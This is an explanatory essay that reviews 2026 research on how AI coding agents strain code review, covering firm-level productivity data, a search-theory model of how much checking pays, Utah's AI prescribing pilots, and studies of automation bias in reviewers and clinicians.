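One company with a public target and unlimited AI tools is an unusual case. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms in its August version, from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records link code changes to calendars, AI tool use, and Jira, a system in which teams list their tasks and mark them as done.

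Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted later or not at all. A firm usually has to get security and legal approval and run a small trial before buying such a tool, which takes some firms much longer than others. Chen and Stratton argue that these delays have little to do with how fast a firm would have grown anyway. That is plausible, though an ambitious firm might also push for faster approval.

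The number of resolved Jira issues is a better measure of finished work than the number of releases. A team resolves an issue once its code is running in the live product, so a release that settles ten issues counts ten times. Issues could have become larger, which would hide a gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

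Woodruff, a software developer and writer, reports the main figures from the November version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). That version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data to August 2026. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting agents in each version.

| | August version | November version, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
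| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | No significant effect; rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The November estimate for issues is higher than the highest value the August version allowed. The new data include five more months, when firms had better agents and more practice with them, so the gain in finished work may be growing. But the sample of firms also changed, so it is risky to conclude much from the difference. In both versions, finished work grew less than code, as Demirer and colleagues also found in public projects.

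In the August version, Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, because after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. In Woodruff's figures from the later version, changes waited nearly 60% longer for a reviewer, the review itself took nearly 60% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

### Did reviewers stop reading?

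Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. People at these firms commented more on each change, and bug reports per developer showed no significant increase. The typical firm seems to have moved people to review, the slow step, much as the economic models imply it should. Woodruff had published an essay making the common claim that large volumes of AI-written code turn review into a formality, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version the next day.

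It is less certain whether reviewers also read more closely. If review labour rose by 43.4% while pull requests rose by 35.7%, each pull request got only about 6% more labour, so most of the extra time was probably spent waiting for a reviewer to start or for the author to respond. Reviewers might have left more comments because they had become more careful, or equally because the code had become worse. Woodruff favours a mixture of both, in which bug reports didn't rise because reviewers caught the faults in poorer code and sent it back.

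Bug reports share some of the weaknesses of reverts, since they record only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that followed AI-written changes. That person's employer then began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

These results seem to conflict with those from the company that doubled its output, where a much smaller share of pull requests got a comment from a person. The size of the increase may explain much of the difference. Pull requests rose by about a third at the firms in the November version, and a firm can handle that by moving people from coding to review. They tripled at the other company, which would have needed three times as many reviewers or much faster ones. Both studies found that the changes people still discussed took longer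 to review and drew more comments. If agents push more firms towards triple the volume, the company that doubled its output may be a better guide to their future than today's average firm.

Firms might find it hard to add reviewers that quickly. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A new employee therefore can't review much until they have learned some part of the program. Developers used to learn a program largely by writing it, so a firm whose agents write the code may also end up with fewer people who can review it. Agents that explain code well could offset some of this.

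The incentive to cut human review could become very large. In a simulation that Woodruff reports from the November version, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year projections are unreliable for a technology changing this quickly, but the direction is consistent with the queueing model. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by setting targets for approval time. A team can meet such a target either by making changes easier to check or by checking them less, and the two would look the same on a dashboard.

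### Changes that agents may not have caused

Review may have been getting lighter for reasons other than agents' contributions. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began to contribute. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories where agents had made no visible contributions, so Awan concludes that wider changes in software development are the better explanation. The developers who worked alongside agents also tested their code somewhat more and wrote 77% longer pull request descriptions.

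Awan's comparison is useful, but it may understate the effect of AI if private use of AI was common in the comparison group. AI could then have made review lighter in both groups, and subtracting one from the other would have cancelled the effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their own comparison.

Automated reviewers haven't clearly made it easier for developers to keep up with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company. They said AI review improved quality and speed, for example by clearing up minor faults, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. The developers with the longest queues may have been the first to try it, which would hide a real benefit in this comparison.

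Review capacity also depends on what the automated reviewer is allowed to do. If it writes comments but a person still has to read the whole change, that person has the comments to read as well. Capacity rises only if the tool lets people read less. It rose at the company that doubled its output because many pull requests got an automated review and no human one.

### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

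Some of the most widely quoted numbers come from firms with a product to sell. Faros AI, for example, sells analytics for engineering managers, who are more likely to buy them if they fear a hidden bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports the company's 2025 figures, which cover more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times were 91% longer and their bug counts 9% higher.

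Part of this could reflect which teams took up AI. Pressure to build a new product quickly could lead a team to adopt AI, merge more code and have slow reviews. If bugs rose by 9% while merged pull requests rose by 98%, there were about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, so "more bugs" is a misleading summary. Smaller changes can't explain the drop, because the average pull request also grew by 154%. The teams may have been making safer changes.

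The company's 2026 figures, reported in *Vibe Coding*, are more worrying. Across 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. A larger number of pull requests can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, which is the most direct sign of falling quality in any of these data. However, the figure comes from a company whose customers have reason to be alarmed by it.

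Jellyfish has a similar commercial interest. It promoted an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper with the message that AI speeds up coding without apparent harm to quality, while business results lag behind. A firm that sees this gap might well buy software to find out where the gains are going. Chen and Stratton state that Jellyfish reviewed their manuscript only to protect proprietary information, so there is less reason to doubt the analysis than the marketing. The sample is still a concern, because firms that pay to measure their engineers' work are probably better organised than most and may be better at keeping review under control.

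Review got slower in Faros AI's data and in Chen and Stratton's, and substantive review also slowed at the company that doubled its output. But the developers in Awan's study reviewed faster. Faros AI's latest figures on faults conflict with Chen and Stratton's bug reports.

### When submitting costs almost nothing

Inside a firm, the people who gain from a pull request and the people who review it have the same employer, so a manager can tell engineers to stop if they flood their colleagues with poor drafts. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and propose changes to, have much less protection. The maintainers who decide which changes to accept are often volunteers, and the proposals come from strangers.

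Writing a plausible change used to take hours, which discouraged people who didn't care much about the project. If an agent lets a stranger submit one after five minutes' work, and a maintainer needs half an hour to establish that it is useless, then ten such submissions take the strangers 50 minutes in total and the maintainer five hours, even if every stranger believes they are helping.

Some open-source projects have reported a rise in poor AI-driven submissions that take up their main developers' time, according to Scientific American. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted programming leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

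Paying for reports makes the problem worse. Curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data over the internet, paid people to report security faults through a bug bounty. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the bounty would end, after a stream of poor reports, many of them apparently AI-written. Dismissing such a report can take a lot of work, because a maintainer who wrongly ignores one may leave a real security hole open. Ending the payments removes a reason to send unchecked reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to look for real faults. To shift some of the burden back to senders, a project could instead ask for a small deposit, refundable if the report is made in good faith, or require a working demonstration of the fault.

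Accurate reports create a harder problem because filtering can't solve it. The serious vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found, for example, needed fixing. For each one, a maintainer has to reproduce the fault, write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish a new version. A team that can handle five vulnerabilities a week but receives 20 will have a backlog of nearly 800 after a year.

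While a vulnerability waits in that queue, an attacker with a similar model may also find it. Handling the most dangerous vulnerabilities first reduces the harm but doesn't shorten the queue. Agents can write the fixes, but maintainers still have to review them. Even a flawless fix protects nobody until people install it, and a hospital that tests every update before installing it has its own backlog of updates to test.

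## How much checking is worth doing, and where to spend it

A reviewer with a long queue has to decide how much time each piece of work deserves. Close reading leaves most of the queue waiting, while skimming lets through faults that somebody has to fix later, usually with more effort. The best amount of checking depends on how often the work has faults, how hard they are to find and how much damage they do.

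### When another minute of checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, builds a model from these quantities. It borrows from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A reviewer looking for a fault is like a lookout scanning the sea for a ship. If neither has any idea where to look, each further minute of looking is as likely to succeed as the one before. When a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

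1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a defect that is there. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of defects, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each extra minute is worth less than the last.

A defect that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on. If a share q of drafts are defective, the first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only when the error rate is above

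q* = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped defect takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold q* is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should check drafts if the AI errs more often than that, and otherwise use them unread.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q*). The table applies this to four error rates.

| Share of drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of drafts with an escaped defect |
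|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

After review, drafts from an AI that errs in 1% of them contain as many defects on average as drafts from an AI that errs in 30%. In both cases, the reviewer stops once the chance of a remaining defect is too small to justify another minute of checking. Worse drafts take longer to reach that threshold, but the threshold depends only on κ, R and c. Better drafts therefore save review time without improving the finished work, until the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it. If a firm uses the saved time to review ten times as many drafts, ten times as many defects will reach users.

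Making the work easier to check, by contrast, lowers both the threshold and the escape rate. Suppose each figure in a report came with a link to its source, and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes. The threshold and the escape rate would both fall to 0.42%, and checking a draft from an AI with a 10% error rate would take 8 minutes instead of 12. If the AI's error rate were only just above the threshold, the reviewer might spend longer than before, because more checking would be worthwhile.

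### The price of over-trust

Over-trust means believing that a system errs less often than it does, and so checking it too little. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts, but the reviewer thinks the figure is 1%. The reviewer spends less than a minute on each draft instead of 12, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. The shorter checks and skipped repairs save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra defects add about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of about 34.

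Measuring only review time would make a reviewer who trusts the AI too much look more productive. Overestimating the AI's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times more often than it does wastes about seven minutes per draft, so it is safer to guess high when the error rate is uncertain.

### Which results survive other assumptions

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one defect that matters, that repairs work, and that reviewers raise no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer sets a checking time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding a defect. The first assumption is often false for real drafts, since a long pull request can easily contain several defects.

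The constant escape rate depends on each minute of looking being equally likely to succeed. When Lijo tried cases where finding a defect gets easier or harder as the search goes on, the rate was no longer constant. If the reviewer stops at the first defect, the rate is 0.60% for an AI that errs in 30% of drafts and 0.84% for one that errs in 2%, so slightly more gets through with the better AI.

The result on over-trust holds more generally. A reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate will check for no longer than one who estimates it correctly, and will let through at least as many defects. This is true no matter how the chance of finding a defect changes over time, though the size of the loss depends on how it changes.

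The model also gives every minute equal weight, which may be wrong when work is queuing. If a minute spent reviewing one draft delays several others, a reviewer's minute might be worth three of anyone else's, and q* would triple to about 2.5%. The silent approvals at the company that doubled its output may have been partly a sensible response to the queue, though by this reasoning they would still have let more defects through.

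### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in 540 short sessions with Claude models, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. Each draft was a brief containing nine financial figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up the figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

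When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. It checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and every figure in every review at 10% and above. The model instead predicts a gradual increase in checking.

In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the time values in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per draft, but the resulting errors lost 135 minutes per draft. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then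 checked nothing.

Skipping the checks was the correct response to a 3% error rate at those prices, so the test shows the harm an incorrect error rate can do, not that AI reviewers naturally trust too much. It also couldn't test whether better drafts leave escaped defects unchanged, because nine lookups always exposed the planted error. The results come from one reviewer model and aren't direct evidence about people.

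### When somebody else pays for the mistake

A reviewer in Lijo's model counts all ten hours of work that an escaped defect causes, even if other people do that work. A reviewer who expected to do only one of those hours would set the threshold for checking at an error rate of 10% instead of 0.85%, and so wouldn't check any drafts from an AI that errs in 5% of them.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict between workers and firms. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. Although the worker knows exactly how good the AI is and chooses the option that suits them best, a tiny difference in ability can make them switch from one way of working to another.

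In the main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average from the ten-point drop when delegating. A worker who is too poor at spotting the AI's errors to bother checking will do the task by hand if that takes 1.39 units of effort, but will delegate if it takes 1.41, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. Success is worth 26 units more to the firm than failure, so the firm loses 2.6 units on average from the drop and gains only about 0.4 from its share of the saved effort.

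A better AI can lower some workers' success rates. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating, so poor checkers who value the effort saved at between 0.7 and 1.4 units now delegate too. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. People who were already delegating without checks improve from 65% to 70%, so the overall effect depends on how many workers are in each group.

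The sudden jumps come partly from assuming that each extra bit of delegation is worth the same to the worker, which makes all or nothing the best choice. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises as someone delegates more, some workers delegate part of their work and the change is smoother, but too little checking still causes losses. They also apply the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, but took about a third less time with the help. That fits the pattern of faster and worse work, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

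Firms could reward checking directly, and in the model this increases the amount of checked delegation. But they would need a measure of checking that people can't easily fake. If a firm paid for review comments, for example, reviewers would probably write more comments without checking the work more carefully.

### What "time saved" leaves out

Skipping checks saves time, so a figure for time saved means little without a figure for errors. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but that figure counted only the models' time. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, by Amdahl's law even instant, perfect drafts would make the work at most 3.7 times as fast.

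For tools that save time but add errors, Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the increase in errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4, with some advice on prompting, took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but the share with the right answer fell from 84.5% to 60%. They therefore saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer takes less time than that to put right, and wrong advice to a client would often take much longer.

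Even the time saved is hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a trial it ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on issues in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

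METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than these estimates.

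Some participants also said that the quality of their work, or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, comparing hours with and without AI means comparing the time spent on work that wasn't equivalent.

Lijo's reanalysis of the first trial shows that the headline figure depends on the choice of average. METR's 19% is the typical proportional increase in the time an issue took. Total hours rose by 24%, because times varied more with AI and the longest jobs weigh heavily in a total. The trial had only 16 developers, and one cautious method gives an interval for the 19% figure that just includes zero.

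The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it. The data are consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues. The closest measure to a defect count is the time developers spent on fixes after review, which averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. That difference isn't statistically significant, and the measure leaves out any faults the reviewers missed.

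### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

A reviewer can't use the threshold q* without knowing the AI's error rate, and the way to learn it is to audit a sample of drafts thoroughly. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row contain no errors is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, an auditor needs enough clean drafts to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about

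k = 3 / q

In Lijo's example, where the threshold is 0.85%, that means auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors. At 15 minutes each, the audits would take 88 hours. If one draft had an error, the number needed would rise to about 560.

Sometimes the rule justifies less checking. The model that wrote Lijo's test briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so the review could have stopped after about 67 clean briefs.

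The rule holds only if the audited drafts are a random sample of the work to come and the auditor finds every error. If the auditor finds only half the errors, the true error rate could be twice the calculated rate. Strictly, a new model version or a new kind of task requires a new count. A firm that changes models every few months might never finish a count for its high-stakes work, though it could reasonably give some weight to the old model's record.

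### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that loosens human checks in stages. Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for twelve months, can be extended, and says that the state isn't endorsing the company's use of AI.

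If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the error rate is probably below 3%. If the first 500 are all correct, it is probably below 0.6%. That may be good enough for mistakes that cause a few days of dry skin, but it is weak evidence about rare and serious ones, such as treating a skin cancer as acne. If that mistake happened once in 2,000 patients, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no cases among the first 500.

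Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before anyone uses them, so they can stop a bad one in time. For the next 400 patients, the review may come after treatment has started, so it mainly protects later patients. The approvals are also less informative if physicians don't read carefully, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it.

The weekly sample should catch common faults but could miss rare ones for a long time. Suppose the AI treats 2,000 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them at random. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would reach two patients a week, but would turn up in the sample only about once a year. Patients' complaints would probably reveal it sooner.

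An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Finding no errors in 250 renewals suggests an overall error rate below about 1.2%, but 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would reveal very little about any one drug. Reviewing 250 renewals per class gives much better evidence on the less common drugs.

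*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) urges caution about the state's approach, though it acknowledges that letting an AI refill stable prescriptions may look like a modest step.

### Putting review where errors cost most

The same AI can need close checking on one task and none on another. In the table, κ stays at 5 minutes and R at 10, and only the loss from an escaped defect changes.

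| Cost of an escaped defect | Error rate above which checking pays | Best checking time if 5% of drafts are wrong | Clean audits needed before checking can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | None | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 9 minutes | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 20 minutes | About 3,600 |

Going from ten hours to 100 adds only 11 minutes of checking, because most defects turn up early in a search. But showing that checking can stop takes ten times as many audits. For high-stakes work, it will often be easier to keep checking than to prove that checking is unnecessary.

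Meta sorts code changes by risk. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the company's RADAR system had reviewed more than 535,000 low- and medium-risk changes and merged over 331,000 of them, while sending riskier ones to people. RADAR's changes typically took about 70% less time than others to go from submission to completion. They were reverted about a third as often and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

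The gain in speed is probably real, but the safety figures don't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do. It handles changes that Meta has already judged safer, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups. Occasional human audits of changes RADAR approves would also help find mistakes in the risk scores before something breaks.

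### What developers say helps

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* draws on 24 interviews and a mid-2026 survey with 2,590 responses. Respondents named the two most helpful changes to how their teams worked, apart from changes to AI review tools. The top choices were expecting authors to review their own code before submitting it (27%), giving reviewers more context about what the author intended (26%), and writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. In a separate ranking of ways to use AI review, respondents' first choice was having authors run it before submission.

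In terms of Lijo's model, self-review lowers the error rate that reviewers face, which should mostly save them time. Explaining the intent of a change makes faults easier to find, which should save time and let fewer defects through. That would favour explanations over self-review, though an author who has to explain a change may also find errors in it.

Some interviewees used to review code less closely when it came from colleagues with a good record. Now they often can't tell how much of a change the colleague has read, so a good record is a weaker guide to the likely error rate. More than half of respondents had become more selective about which parts of a change they looked at, and 36% assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it.

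These rankings measure opinion, and people may like a practice because it moves work to somebody else. The rankings are also biased towards common practices. Only 12% of respondents had seen their team use review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, yet 10% of all respondents put them in their top two. If people chose only among practices they had seen, roughly four in five of those who had seen this one put it in their top two. The response rate was under 10%, and all the responses came from one company.

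### What code review is for

A reviewer who finds no defects may still have learned how part of the program works. This learning has no value in Lijo's model. If it is valuable in practice, a firm should review more than the model implies, unless people can learn the same things with less effort in other ways.

Houck, a researcher at DX, which measures developers' productivity, argues that teams use review to share knowledge, teach junior engineers how experienced ones think and build a sense of shared ownership. Houck wants AI to handle routine checks so that people can concentrate on changes that need judgement. Houck attributes much of the strain on review to old bad habits, such as large, poorly explained changes. In a 2016 Microsoft study that Houck cites, only 26% of developers said they always wrote a detailed description of their changes.

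Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, replied a month later in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). Laycock agrees that these benefits matter but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to get them. People could discuss alternatives before building one, junior engineers could learn by working alongside senior ones, and automated tests could enforce the design. Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as changes to the architecture, changes that affect security, or anything the team feels unsure about.

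Both writers would automate routine checks and have people read the riskiest changes. They disagree mainly about whether people should read the ordinary changes in between, and whether teams that stop reading them would make up for the lost learning in other ways. Laycock's alternatives also take time. Two people can't sit together through every change when agents produce hundreds a week, although one design session could cover many changes.

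The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* partly supports each side. Among respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 62% said their exchanges with code authors now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. That favours Laycock, since mandatory review doesn't seem to be protecting this benefit. But respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with how the code works, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee was reluctant to automate review because they saw it as the main way to understand what was happening in the product.

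Laycock's exceptions also need reviewers who know the program well. If a team stops reading ordinary changes, someone on it would have to learn enough about the program from design sessions and from running the software to judge a dangerous change.

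## Why people miss errors in work they did not do

In Lijo's model, a 15-minute check finds 95% of defects if a defect takes five minutes to find on average. If distraction raises that average to ten minutes, the same check finds only 78%. When one draft in ten is faulty, the share that goes out with a defect rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. The reviewer probably won't notice the increase, because a draft with a missed defect looks the same to them as a draft without one.

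Reviewers can be slow to find faults because they have come to rely on the system, because they lack the understanding that comes from doing the work, because the work looks polished, or because faults are rare.

### Watching for rare faults

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. One traditional way to keep plant operators alert was to make them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Code reviewers could easily fill in a compulsory checklist in the same way, without taking in the code.

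As agents improve, reviewing their work becomes more like watching that display. A reviewer who reads ten changes a day encounters a serious fault about once a day if one change in ten has one, but only about once every five months if one in a thousand does. In the months between faults, the reviewer gets no reward for reading carefully.

The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to review, because a reviewer chooses what to read next, can take a break, and usually finds small things to comment on. The rarity of errors can't fully explain why people miss them, because people miss many errors even in experiments where errors are common.

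### Relying on a system that is usually right

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than it needs. Automation bias means accepting its recommendations while disregarding evidence against them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research on both, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who reviews one agent's change while answering questions from three others is in a similar position. Automation bias makes people miss problems that the system fails to flag, and also makes them follow its wrong advice.

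Experts were susceptible to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These studies long predate language models, but newer experiments in medicine mostly agree with them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

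| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. Anyone who accepted all of the last 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the table, very experienced readers would have scored about 71% on those cases and inexperienced readers about 62%. The inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones. Since most suggestions were correct, their checking introduced more errors than it fixed.

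*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

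Physicians who received the faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning score was 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, so they often resisted it.

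The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores and so explain part of the gap. Physicians with no AI might have scored somewhere in between. The trial also included no untrained physicians, so although 20 hours of training didn't remove the problem, it may have reduced it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found an early example of the same problem when they gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right overall, and advice on prompting doesn't seem to have helped. Lijo points out that over-trust isn't the only possible explanation, because consultants with little to lose from a wrong answer might have checked very little even if they knew how often GPT-4 erred.

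Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary work than in experiments that plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. The result suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it can't show whether they would have caught a serious error in those assessments.

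### When careless work looks careful

Before AI, careless work often had visible flaws, such as inconsistent names or a missing description, that led reviewers to read a pull request closely. An agent can produce tidy code, tests and a confident description even when the logic is wrong. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

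It seems plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly. There is better evidence that programmers have trouble finding errors in plausible code.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have suggested that people could review assertions instead of reading the whole program. Each participant saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. About half of the assertions were wrong.

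The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The wrong assertion for it failed when a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced programmers were more accurate.

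Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. The extra time may have helped them find errors, but they may also have slowed down because they were already suspicious. Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They often tried an example that might break an assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Requiring people to try such an example before they decide might help them catch more errors.

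The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would write fewer wrong ones, but people might not be better at spotting those that remained. However, the participants worked for a $12 gift card and might have been more careful with a program they were responsible for.

Developers report being more suspicious of AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. Respondents also relied less on the author's record when the author was an AI, and found plausible code hard to validate without knowing the project or who was accountable for the change.

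This suspicion doesn't always affect decisions. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

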